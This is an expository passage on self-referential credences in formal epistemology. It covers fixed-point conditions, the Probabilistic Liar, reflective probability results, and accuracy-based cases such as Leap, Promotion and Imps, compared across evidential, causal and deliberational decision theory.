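But hardly anyone needs a rule that does best in every possible world. Suppose that one rule beats another by 10 units in ordinary circumstances, but there is one chance in a thousand of living in a world where people lose 1,000 units for using it. The expected advantage is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 units, so the rule is still worth using. There might just as easily be a world where people lose units for using the other rule. Without evidence favoring either possibility, the two roughly cancel out.

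The magic world gives magic to everyone who has a particular belief, whether they got it from a rule, a hypnotist or a blow to the head, so it also doesn't punish anyone for using a rule. The strict sugar pill and James's leap work in the same way. So does Reaber's murderous mind reader, who kills people for credences near 0 or 1 and doesn't care how they came by them. If decision theory left out every case in which the world responds to an internal state, it wouldn't cover any of these, even though people do have to take pills and jump over gaps.

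It makes more sense to leave out only the worlds where the outcome depends on how a person chose her belief. Suppose the outcome depends on which belief she holds but not on how she chose it, she has finitely many beliefs to choose from, and she is right about what each would lead to. The present-opinion rule then ranks the beliefs by how good they would be for her, so it picks one that is at least as good as any other. The S*ₙ* sentences show why the list of beliefs must be finite, or at least have a best member.

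She does have to be right about what each belief would lead to. Someone who lives in the magic world but has never heard how magic works there has no reason, under the present-opinion rule, to believe that she can do it. She first has to learn that believing gives people magic, and she can't learn that by asking which beliefs would benefit her. So the magic world shows that the decision to believe in one's own magic can come before the evidence for that magic, but not that decisions can come before all beliefs, since this decision depends on already having a belief about how magic works.

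## Finding the degrees of belief that would be correct if held

If someone knows how the chance of a proposition depends on her credence in it, she can work out which credences would be correct if she held them. She can do this without any premise about what she wants, and before asking which of those credences would be best for her.

She writes down the dependence function and solves *f*(*c*) = *c*. On a graph with her credence on the horizontal axis and the chance on the vertical axis, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal line on which chance equals credence.

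### Three worked examples

For the weaker sugar pill, the equation is *c* = 0.2 + 0.6*c*. Subtracting 0.6*c* from both sides leaves 0.4*c* = 0.2, so 0.5 is the only fixed point.

A belief can have a fixed point even if holding it more strongly makes it less likely to be true. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) uses the philosopher Hilary Greaves's example of Alice, whose insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide what she thinks, and if her credence in promotion is *c*, her chance of getting it is 1 − *c*. Solving *c* = 1 − *c* gives 0.5, so she would be correct to think promotion as likely as not.

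Some functions have several fixed points. Suppose a mind reader fills an urn so that the share of red balls equals a person's credence in A. He draws a ball three times, putting it back each time, and makes A true if at least two of the draws are red. The chance of three reds is *c*³ and the chance of exactly two is 3*c*²(1 − *c*), so the chance of A is *f*(*c*) = 3*c*² − 2*c*³. Setting this equal to *c* and rearranging gives *c*(2*c* − 1)(*c* − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. A credence of 0.7 would be wrong, because it would make the chance of A 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.343 = 0.784. The equation doesn't determine which of the three correct credences the person should have.

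Let X be the self-referential sentence "my credence in X is below 1/2". Its dependence function is 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upward, as in the graded version of Laila's case. A fixed point below 1/2 would have to equal 1, and a fixed point at or above 1/2 would have to equal 0, so the function has no fixed point. Bowen calls such a sentence the Probabilistic Liar, after the old puzzle about the sentence "this sentence is false". Alice's promotion would have the same dependence function if her boss promoted her exactly when her credence in promotion was below 1/2, and every credence she could have would then be wrong.

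### Why a rational credence has to be a fixed point

Reaber supports the demand for a fixed point with a formal argument from the Principal Principle, a rule the American philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980. Roughly, if you are certain that the chance of A is *x* and have no inside information about the outcome, your credence in A should be *x*. For example, someone who is certain that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads before the toss.

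Let *t* be the moment when a mind reader measures a person's credence in A. Let P stand for her credences at *t*, and let P(A) = *c*. The mind reader will set the chance of A to *f*(*c*), and she is certain of this. The argument then runs as follows:

1. P(A) = P(A, given that P(A) = *c*). She is already certain that her credence in A is *c*, so assuming it changes nothing.
2. P(A, given that P(A) = *c*) = P(A, given that P(A) = *c* and the chance of A is *f*(*c*)). She is certain that a credence of *c* leads to a chance of *f*(*c*), so this assumption adds nothing either.
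3. P(A, given that P(A) = *c* and the chance of A is *f*(*c*)) = *f*(*c*). This is the Principal Principle. It applies because both assumptions are about events up to the time when the chance is in place, and neither gives away whether A will happen.

It follows that *c* = *f*(*c*).

The first step relies on the strong assumptions that she has perfect introspection, meaning that she is certain of the truth about her own credences, and that she knows it is *t*. Suppose that the weaker pill responds to a patient's credence at noon, and that she has no clock. She thinks it equally likely that it is noon now and that noon has already passed, in which case her credence at noon was 0.3 and the chance is 0.38. Her credence *c* should then be the average of 0.38 and 0.2 + 0.6*c*, which is about 0.41. This is the right credence for someone who doesn't know what time it is, even though it isn't a fixed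 point of *f*.

In general, her credence in A should equal the chance of A she expects, averaged over the credences she thinks she might have at *t*. When she is certain of both the chance and her credence at *t*, this reduces to the requirement that her credence be a fixed point.

The argument is about getting the chances right and ignores practical value. Rinard judges beliefs by the same standards as actions, so she could accept the whole argument as an account of accuracy and still tell James's climber to be overconfident.

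### When a fixed point must exist

X has no fixed point because its function jumps over the diagonal at 1/2. If the function had no jumps, it would have a fixed point. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a compact, convex region of *n*-dimensional space to itself has one. A region is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The possible credences in one proposition form such a region, the interval from 0 to 1.

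To prove this for a single proposition, let *g*(*c*) = *f*(*c*) − *c*, the gap between the chance and the credence. Chances lie between 0 and 1, so *g*(0) is at least 0 and *g*(1) is at most 0. If either gap is 0, the credence at that end is a fixed point. Otherwise *g* is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and because it is continuous, it must be 0 at some credence in between, where *f*(*c*) = *c*. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon used this reasoning in 1954 to argue that a public election forecast can come true even if it sways voters.

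Brouwer's full theorem is needed when several credences matter at once. Suppose that the chance of A is one minus a person's credence in B, and the chance of B is her credence in A. Her two credences are a point in a square, and they match the resulting chances only when both are 0.5. Reaber notes that this extends to any finite number of credences, but that infinitely many require further restrictions.

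Continuity means that tiny changes in credence make only tiny changes in the chance. The chance is not continuous if Alice's boss promotes her only when her credence is below 1/2. To follow this rule, he would have to distinguish a credence of 0.5 from any lower credence, however close. Reaber argues that no real measurement of a continuous quantity is this exact. If Alice is sure that her boss can measure her credence only inexactly, the chance she should expect will change gradually with her credence.

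A continuous function guarantees a fixed point, but not always one that a person can rely on. In an example of Reaber's, the mind reader measures a person's credence in A at noon and at one o'clock, and sets the chance of A to the difference between the two readings. If her credence is the same both times, the chance is 0, so 0 is the only steady credence that is correct. But once the noon reading is 0, the chance will equal her credence at one o'clock, so any credence she has then will be correct. If she expects at noon to move to 0.4 by one o'clock, she has to think that the chance of A will be 0.4, so her noon credence of 0 is wrong.

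### Smoothing the function

If the jump causes the trouble, one response is to deny that real cases have jumps. Suppose that Alice's boss always promotes her if her credence is 0.49 or less and never if it is 0.51 or more. Between those values, her chance of promotion falls in a straight line, so *f*(*c*) = (0.51 − *c*)/0.02. Setting this equal to *c* gives 0.51 = 1.02*c*, or *c* = 0.5, so a credence of 0.5 would be correct.

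But she has very little room for error, since a credence of 0.505 would cut her chance to 0.25. Narrowing the band in which the boss is unsure makes the line steeper and the fixed point harder for her to hit, but a fixed point exists as long as the band has any width.

Alice also has to be sure that the boss is inexact, which Reaber counts as a weakness of this response. Even a small doubt is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that he is a perfect mind reader and a 90% chance that he is inexact in the way just described. Just below 1/2, her expected chance of promotion is close to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. At exactly 1/2, it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. The expected chance drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so she again has no fixed point.

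X is about the credence itself, so it doesn't matter for X whether a boss could misread that credence. One could say instead that human credences are vague, so that someone near 1/2 may have neither a credence below 1/2 nor one at or above it. Reaber replies that a mind reader could decide in advance how to treat each borderline case. As long as the person can tell which treatment she will get, she faces the same problem. This reply works for Alice's boss, but applying it to X would require adding a rule for borderline cases to the sentence.

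### Being slightly unsure of one's own credence

Another response drops the assumption of perfect introspection. Suppose Alice's credence in promotion is 1/2, but she thinks it equally likely that her credence is below 1/2 and that it isn't. Her expected chance of promotion is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which matches her credence. Reaber accepts that this would satisfy the Principal Principle but doubts that people can control their introspective errors well enough to be unsure in exactly the right way.

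Bowen sets out an argument by the philosopher Michael Caie which shows that anyone with consistent credences has to be unsure in some such way about X. Caie assumes only that a person is more than 50% confident of the truth about whether her credence in X is below 1/2. Suppose it is below 1/2. Then she is more than 50% confident that it is, which is the same as having a credence above 1/2 in X. That is a contradiction, so her credence in X must be at least 1/2. She is then more than 50% confident that it is at least 1/2, and so more than 50% confident that X is false. Her credences in X and in its negation therefore add up to more than 1, which is inconsistent.

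Caie concludes that rational credences don't always have to obey the laws of probability, and he also argues for this on grounds of accuracy. He finds it implausible that rationality could require someone to have poor knowledge of her own mind. Bowen shares that worry but thinks being confident in both a sentence and its negation is no better.

Her knowledge of her own mind would have to be only slightly imprecise, according to a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, presents the result as a loophole in a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, because it would then contain a liar sentence. Christiano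 and his colleagues proved that a language can nevertheless contain a symbol for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to its sentences, and that the reasoner can know those probabilities to any desired precision.

Their condition is that if a reasoner's credence in a sentence lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, she is certain that it does. Applied to X, this rules out every credence except 0.5. If her credence in X were 0.4, she would be certain that it lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so she would be certain of X, and her credence would be 1. If it were 0.6, she would be certain that it lay between 0.5 and 0.7, so her credence in X would be 0. If it is exactly 0.5, she is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and in every narrower interval around 0.5, but none of these intervals settles whether it is below 0.5. She can be 50% confident that it is very slightly below 0.5 and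 50% confident that it isn't, which is the same as having a credence of 0.5 in X.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that introduced the result to a wider audience, uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The reasoner assigns it a probability of 30% and thinks there is a 30% chance that her own probability is slightly below 30%, which would make the sentence true. In a reply to the post, a contributor defends the loss of exactness by saying that he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes code.

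The reasoner's credence in X isn't correct, though the loss does seem small. Her credence is exactly 0.5, not below it, so X is false, and anyone who could see her credence would give X a probability of 0. The dependence function still has no fixed point. She has gained a set of credences that are consistent with each other and that she can't see to be wrong.

The proof relies on a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which generalizes Brouwer's theorem to functions that send each point to a set of points. If the region is compact and convex, each set is non-empty and convex, and the graph includes its own edges, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. For X, the function sends credences below 1/2 to the set containing only 1, and credences above 1/2 to the set containing only 0. It sends 1/2 itself to the whole interval from 0 to 1, which fills the jump in the graph with a vertical line.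 The diagonal crosses that line at 1/2, which belongs to its own set.

Christiano and his colleagues work with assignments of probabilities to infinitely many sentences, so they need an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. Their function maps each assignment to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement that one of its probabilities lies inside a given interval. An assignment that belongs to its own set gives probability 1 to these true statements about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that can consult the device.

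Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but does not give a way to compute it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, later described an algorithm that computes probabilities for every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a proof of a stranger drawback: every assignment of this kind puts all its probability on non-standard models, which contain numbers besides the ordinary ones. X gives an idea of why. The reasoner is certain that her credence in X is within 1/*n* of 0.5 for every ordinary whole number *n*, but she is also 50% confident that it is below 0.5. If it is below, the shortfall must be greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction.

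A little uncertainty about oneself doesn't remove every paradox of this type either. In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter considers a sentence L, "the rational credence in L is 0". He assumes that it can never be rational to give any credence to a claim of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". If A is L, both halves of this claim mean the same thing, so the claim is equivalent to L, and the rational credence in L is 0. But that is L itself, so L is proved, and a proved sentence deserves some credence. The argument requires neither perfect introspection nor the assumption that every sentence is either true or false.

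One can test Christiano's approach on a version of L which states that a reasoner's credence in it is 0. If her credence were above 0, she would be certain that it was, and so certain that the sentence was false. Her credence therefore has to be 0, which makes the sentence true. She avoids contradiction only because she can't be certain that her credence is exactly 0, and the approach still leaves her with no credence in a true sentence.

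### Suspending judgment

One response that Schechter lists is that sentences like L have no rational credence. Bowen similarly argues that a rational person should suspend judgment on X, which she distinguishes from having a credence of 0.5. Suppose three coins have unknown biases, and for each one you suspend judgment on whether it will land heads. It seems that you should also suspend judgment on whether all three will. But if you had a credence of 0.5 in heads for each coin and the tosses were independent, your credence in three heads would be 0.125, so you would be fairly confident that the coins won't all land heads.

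On Bowen's account, suspending judgment means having an imprecise credence. A set of credence functions represents the person's opinion, as if she were a committee whose members each had exact credences. She suspends judgment on a proposition if the committee's credences in it range from below 0.5 to above it, for example from 0.2 to 0.7. The credences in its negation then range from 0.3 to 0.8, so she suspends judgment on that too.

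Caie's argument doesn't apply to such a person, because Caie assumes that she has a single credence in X. Bowen also thinks that nothing in her attitude pushes her toward 0 or 1, since X is then plausibly neither true nor false.

Reaber objects that imprecise credences suit people who don't know the chances. Suppose that Alice's boss promotes her only if all her credences in promotion are below 1/2, and that she tries to get around this by having credences from 0.2 to 0.8. She knows the boss's rule, so she knows that her chance of promotion is now 0, and by the Principal Principle she should be certain that she won't get it. One could relax the principle to require only that the chance fall within her range, but then a range from 0 to 1 would always pass. Reaber points out that if it is ever irrational to be this noncommittal, it is irrational for someone who knows the exact chance.

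That seems decisive in Alice's case. For X, Bowen can reply that there is no separate chance to know about, only the sentence and the attitude toward it. But someone who has no single credence has no credence below 1/2, so it is hard to see why X wouldn't simply be false of her.

Bowen herself raises a version of this difficulty with the sentence β, "all my credences in β are below 1/2", where suspending judgment no longer helps. If a person's credences in β range from 0.2 to 0.8, β is false, and she can see that it is. But if she therefore lowers them all to near 0, β becomes true. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate what the person's attitude to β is, and she represents this with a set of sets of credence functions. A new sentence about indeterminate attitudes brings the problem back, and each time Bowen proposes a further layer of indeterminacy. She observes that solutions to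 the original liar paradox face the same kind of regress. Her solution is therefore no worse than they are, but it leaves a person with no settled opinion about what her attitude to β is.

### Accepting that no credence is rational

X, and a boss who can read minds perfectly, may leave a person with nothing rational to think. Reaber calls this a theoretical dilemma. He finds it intuitively obvious that no such dilemmas exist, but thinks every argument he knows for their strict impossibility fails.

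One such argument is that people can't have a duty to do the impossible, so the standards must relax when nobody can meet them. Reaber answers that the relaxed standards would have to let a person defy the Principal Principle, break the laws of probability or ignore her evidence that the chance depends on her credence, which would be odd. He suspects that the argument would become a dispute over how to use the word "rational".

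A more tempting proposal is to get as close as possible to a fixed point. For X, the gap between her credence *c* and the truth is 1 − *c* if *c* is below 1/2, and *c* otherwise. This gap is smallest, at 0.5, when *c* is exactly 1/2, so on this proposal she should have a credence of 1/2 even though she would then know that X was false.

Reaber has two technical objections. First, sometimes no credence is closest. If *f*(0) = 1/2 and *f*(*c*) = *c*/2 for every *c* above 0, the gap at any positive credence is *c*/2, which can be arbitrarily small but never 0. Second, subtraction may not be the right way to measure closeness. A credence of 0.5 in something with a chance of 0.61 is off by 0.11, and a credence of 0 in something with a chance of 0.1 is off by only 0.1, but the second could be the worse mistake because it is total disbelief in something that might well happen.

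His main objection is that the proposal misunderstands what is wrong with a credence that differs from the chance. If you know both, he thinks any difference is "simply nuts", and a small one is no less so. He allows that action may be different, because someone who does nearly the best thing may be more rational than someone who does much worse. So a person who has to act on her credence in a case with no fixed point could still have a practical reason to prefer a credence close to the chance.

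An agent who bets according to her credence in X can be made to lose money whatever that credence is. Suppose a bookmaker knows her credence *c* and can either buy from her or sell to her, at a price of *c*, a ticket that pays 1 if X is true. If *c* is below 1/2, X is true, so he buys the ticket and she loses 1 − *c*. If *c* is 1/2 or more, X is false, so he sells her the ticket and she loses *c*. Either way, she loses at least 1/2. *Self-referential probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) suggests that an agent in such a case shouldn't bet with her credences. That is good advice, though it breaks the usual link between how confident people are and which bets they should accept.

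Reaber thinks that strict dilemmas probably arise only for idealized agents, who know exactly what their credences are and when the measurement takes place. But some of his examples without these idealizations are still disturbing. In one, a scanner starts to glow when a person's credence in A rises to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, and stops when it falls to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.2. At an unannounced moment the scanner will pop and stop responding to her. If it is glowing then, the chance of A will be about 0.1, and if it isn't, about 0.9. While the scanner is dark, she has reason to raise her credence, but once it glows, she has reason to lower her credence again. Reaber tentatively suggests that her credence may swing back and forth until the pop, although it isn't clear what new information would cause each swing.

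Another example, the Guessing Game, needs no scanner. Some time after a moment *t*, a questioner will ask a person whether she thinks her credence in A at *t* was probably above 1/2. If she answers that it probably wasn't, he will set the chance of A to about 0.9. If she gives any other answer, or none, he will set it to about 0.1. She intends to answer truthfully. She has no clock, but when he asks, she will be sure that *t* has passed.

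If she settles on a low credence and keeps it, she will report it and make A likely, while settling on a high one will lead her to make A unlikely. Her only hope is to have a credence near 1/2 as *t* approaches and to move to about 0.9 or 0.1 later, at the latest once she knows what she has answered. Reaber finds it unclear why her credence would move like that, since she may or may not learn by introspection after *t* what it was. He also wonders whether she could answer in a funny voice, so that she wouldn't know whether the questioner would count it as a straight answer, but he points out that a standard for beliefs can hardly require anyone to do this.

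## Choosing beliefs by their expected accuracy

Requiring a credence to be a fixed point doesn't always single out one credence. The person whose credence fills the urn has three correct credences to choose from, and someone who considers X has none. Epistemic utility theory instead ranks credences by how close they are to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* also calls it "accuracy-first epistemology". Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes it as ordinary decision theory in which accuracy is what is valued.

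Accuracy seems safer to pursue than money or happiness. A million dollars for believing that pigs can fly doesn't make the farmer's belief any more accurate, so the offer has no weight, and neither does the promise of heaven. On the usual measure, a mistake about one proposition lowers accuracy by at most 1, so accuracy about that proposition can't outweigh everything else the way an infinite reward does in Pascal's wager.

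### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If she also has a credence of 0.2 in strong wind and the day is rainy but calm, her total is 0.09 + 0.2² = 0.13. Some writers divide the total by the number of propositions, which would give 0.065 here, but the calculations below use totals.

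If the chance of rain is *p* and her credence is *c*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*c* − *p*)² is the mismatch between her credence and the chance. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the chance. It is zero when the chance is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when the chance is 0.5.

She can't affect the weather, so she gets the best expected score by setting *c* equal to *p*. This result depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, a forecaster who thought rain 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for a credence of 0.7 and only 0.3 for a credence of 1, so she would do better to be certain.

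The own-lights rule still fails when accuracy is the utility. Judged by its own lights, a credence of *c* in rain has an expected score of *c*(1 − *c*), which is lowest, and therefore best, at 0 and 1. A forecaster following the rule would have to be certain of rain or certain of no rain, and the rule wouldn't determine which. Epistemic utility theorists therefore judge all the candidate credences by one set of probabilities, or look for credences that score better than others whatever happens.

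### The accuracy argument for the probability axioms

Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. No credence may be negative, a proposition that is bound to be true must have a credence of 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true must be the sum of the credences in each. So credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

An older defence of these axioms is that people who break them will accept sets of bets that are sure to lose money. Carr notes that many philosophers found this unsatisfying because it gives a practical reason for consistency rather than an epistemic one. In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce offered an argument from accuracy instead.

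Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which add up to 1.2. She could subtract 0.1 from each to get 0.6 and 0.4. If it rains, this lowers her total squared error from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it doesn't rain, it lowers the error from 0.74 to 0.72. The new credences are more accurate in either case, so they dominate the old ones.

We can plot her two credences as a point in a square to see why. The truth is at one of two opposite corners, (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the consistent pairs of credences are the points on the straight line between these corners. From any point off the line, moving to the nearest point on the line brings her closer to both corners. Once she is on the line, she can move closer to one corner only by moving away from the other. For instance, changing her credences from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 makes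 them more accurate if it rains and less accurate if it doesn't.

The same thing happens when one proposition implies another. A six is an even number, so a credence of 0.3 that a die will land on six is inconsistent with a credence of 0.2 that it will land on an even number. Changing both credences to 0.25 gives a better score however the die lands: 1.125 instead of 1.13 for a six, 0.625 instead of 0.73 for a two or four, and 0.125 instead of 0.13 for an odd number.

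Joyce proved that, for a range of accuracy measures, every inconsistent set of credences has some other set that dominates it. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that accuracy also supports conditionalization, the rule that when a person learns E, her new credence in A should equal her earlier credence in A assuming E. For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number should raise her credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

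All these arguments depend on the assumption that a person's credences don't affect the events those credences are about. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are more accurate than 0.7 and 0.5 in both kinds of weather, but this is a reason to switch only if switching won't change the weather. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, compare this assumption with a similar one in textbook decision theory. Greaves dropped the assumption in her 2013 paper "Epistemic Decision Theory" and tested the accuracy rule on cases where credences do affect the events they are about.

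### Leap

Leap resembles the case of James's mountaineer. A jumper's chance of clearing a gap equals his credence that he will clear it, so *f*(*c*) = *c* and every credence is a fixed point. The mismatch is always zero, so the expected score is *c*(1 − *c*). This is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, 0.09 for a credence of 0.9, and 0 for credences of 0 and 1.

Under the accuracy rule, he should therefore be certain, but being certain that he will make it and being certain that he will fall rank equally. He needs a practical preference for staying alive to choose between them. Carr reports that Greaves accepts that only the two extreme credences are rational in such a case, because only they are sure to match the truth perfectly.

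Carr disagrees, using a gentler version called Handstand. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt could stop you from doing a handstand, and that your chance of success will equal your credence in it. Suppose your earlier credence in success, conditional on what the teacher says, was 0.5. Conditionalization then requires a credence of 0.5, which the accuracy rule forbids.

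Carr gives three arguments that the evidence may support a credence of 0.5. You might have good evidence, from experience or even from brain scans, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in these situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure, so a symmetrical credence seems at least permissible. And it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty in success and certainty in failure but nothing in between.

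The argument from self-knowledge is the most persuasive. If you know that your credence in success will be 0.5, your chance of success will be 0.5, and your credence will match it exactly. Its expected score of 0.25 comes entirely from uncertainty about the outcome. The accuracy rule penalizes your credence for this uncertainty because a different credence would have made the handstand easier to predict, but the difficulty of predicting the handstand doesn't seem to be a fault in your credence.

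For the weaker sugar pill, the dependence function is *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*, and the expected score is 0.2 + 0.2*c* − 0.2*c*². The expected score is worst at the fixed point of 0.5, the only credence that would match the patient's chance of recovery. It is 0.25 there and 0.2 at credences of 0 and 1.

If she is certain that she will recover, her chance of recovery is 0.8. The gap between her credence and her chance adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her expected score, but the uncertainty of the outcome now adds only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. She is more often close to the truth because recovery has become more predictable. Yet to follow the accuracy rule, she must keep a credence that she knows is too high. If she corrects it to 0.8, her chance falls to 0.68 and her expected score worsens to about 0.23.

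James's climber with *f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.7*c* is in a similar position. Complete certainty has an expected score of 0.1, compared with about 0.22 at his fixed point of two thirds. Matching the chance and being close to the truth on average are different aims when a credence can change the chance. Here the second aim favors complete certainty, which also gives him the best chance of survival.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, criticises accuracy as a goal more generally, and Carr mentions a related case of his. A patient's belief that she will recover would make her recover, but her evidence is that 80% of people with her illness don't recover. Intuitively, she isn't required to believe that she will recover just because the belief would turn out true. This is clearest if she doesn't know about the belief's effect. If she does, the 80% figure is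 weak evidence about what would happen if she believed she would recover, because it may come mostly from patients who didn't believe they would.

### Promotion

In Promotion, the case of Alice and her insecure boss, *f*(*c*) = 1 − *c*. Carr takes another example of this kind from the television comedy *Arrested Development*. An actor auditioning to play a frightened prison inmate is more likely to get the part if he expects to fail, because his fear will then be real.

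Putting 1 − *c* into the formula gives Alice an expected score of (1 − *c*)³ + *c*³ = 1 − 3*c* + 3*c*². If she is certain either way, she will be wrong and score 1. Her best credence is 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25. The table compares her with the jumper and the patient, with values rounded to two decimal places.

| Credence | Expected score in Leap | Expected score with the weaker pill | Expected score in Promotion |
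|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

A credence of 0.5 is also Alice's only fixed point, so in Promotion the accuracy rule gives the answer that seems right. But this agreement depends on the symmetry of the case. Suppose her boss were less insecure and her chance were 1 − 0.5*c*. Her fixed point would be two thirds, with an expected score of about 0.222. A credence of 0.625 would give the best expected score, about 0.219, and would make her chance 0.6875. Under the accuracy rule, she should slightly underrate her chances to make her promotion slightly more predictable.

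### Imps and the epistemic bribe

Greaves's most troublesome case is Imps. Emily is walking in a garden where she can plainly see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind. If *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5*x* of coming out. Emily has to choose a credence that there is a child in front of her and, for each of the other ten, a credence that the child will come out.

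If she accepts that the child is there (*x* = 1), each of the ten other children has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which adds 0.25 per child to her inaccuracy score, for a total of 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies that the child is there (*x* = 0), she scores the maximum of 1 for that mistake. But all ten others are then certain to come out, and she can predict this with full confidence, so her total is 1 + 0 = 1. Because this total is lower, the accuracy rule requires her to deny the existence of a child she is looking at.

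This is an epistemic bribe, in which Emily holds one plainly false belief and many of her other beliefs become more accurate in return. She gets the full benefit only from a complete denial. If she always matches her other credences to the children's chances, her expected total inaccuracy is 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*², which rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 1.

The answer also depends on how many children are in the summerhouse. With *n* children inside, Emily's total expected inaccuracy is *n*/4 if she believes that the child she sees on the grass is there, and 1 if she denies it. She should therefore believe it if there are three children inside and disbelieve it if there are five. With exactly four, every credence in the visible child has the same expected total, provided that she adjusts her other credences to fit. It is hard to believe that what she should think about the child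 on the grass depends on how many children are in the summerhouse.

Konek and Levinstein point out that this particular bribe works only on some measures of accuracy, but that for any measure someone could design a bribe that works. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the penalty is −ln of the credence one gave to whatever turned out true. The penalty for completely denying a truth is then infinite, so Emily won't give the visible child a credence of zero. But if she is certain that the child is there, her total expected penalty is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, while with a credence of 0.05 it is about 4.2. She should still be nearly certain that the child isn't there.

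Once Emily has accepted the bribe, she can also describe credences that are better than her own. She knows that eleven children are on the grass or about to be, and that being certain of all eleven would match the facts perfectly. But if she became certain of the child in front of her, each of the other ten would have only an even chance of coming out. If she stayed certain that they would, her expected total inaccuracy would be 10 × 0.5 = 5. Konek and Levinstein base their reply on this difference between how well credences fit the world and how adopting them would change it.

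### Three versions of decision theory

Greaves considers whether the trouble comes from the decision theory combined with accuracy. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by how good the world would probably be if one took it, while causal decision theory counts only what the option would cause. The two differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. The standard example is the predictor's past decision in Newcomb's paradox.

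In the evidential version, a person calculates her expected score for each credence on the assumption that she adopts it. In the causal version, she calculates the score a credence would get under each hypothesis about what her credences would cause, then weights those scores by how probable she finds each hypothesis. The two versions agree in Leap, Promotion and Imps because the credence itself causes the facts. Both recommend 0 or 1 in Leap, 0.5 in Promotion and denial in Imps.

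The two rules disagree if Alice's boss predicts her credence instead of reading her mind. Suppose he made his decision yesterday, based on a reliable prediction of her credence today. The evidential rule still recommends 0.5. Under the causal rule, she should keep whatever credence she has, because her credence today can't affect yesterday's decision. But if her credence is 0.8, that is evidence that her chance was 0.2. If she then moves to 0.2, that is evidence that her chance was 0.8.

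Deliberational decision theory is a form of causal decision theory designed for such cases. It requires that a choice still look best once the agent considers that she is about to make it. For Alice, this rules out every credence except 0.5, because that is the only one that agrees with the evidence she has about the boss's decision when she is about to adopt it. The theory leads to the fixed points whenever a credence is a sign of the facts but not a cause of them.

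Now suppose that the summerhouse children also acted on a prediction and have already come out or stayed in, so Emily can no longer influence them. Denying that there is a child on the grass would lower her accuracy by 1 and gain her nothing, so under the causal and deliberational rules she should believe the child is there. Under the evidential rule she should deny it, because people who do so generally find all the children outside.

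| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps | Deny the child | Deny the child | Deny the child |
| Leap with a predictor | 0 or 1 | Keep one's present credence | Any credence |
| Promotion with a predictor | 0.5 | Keep one's present credence | 0.5 |
| Imps with a predictor | Deny the child | Admit the child | Admit the child |

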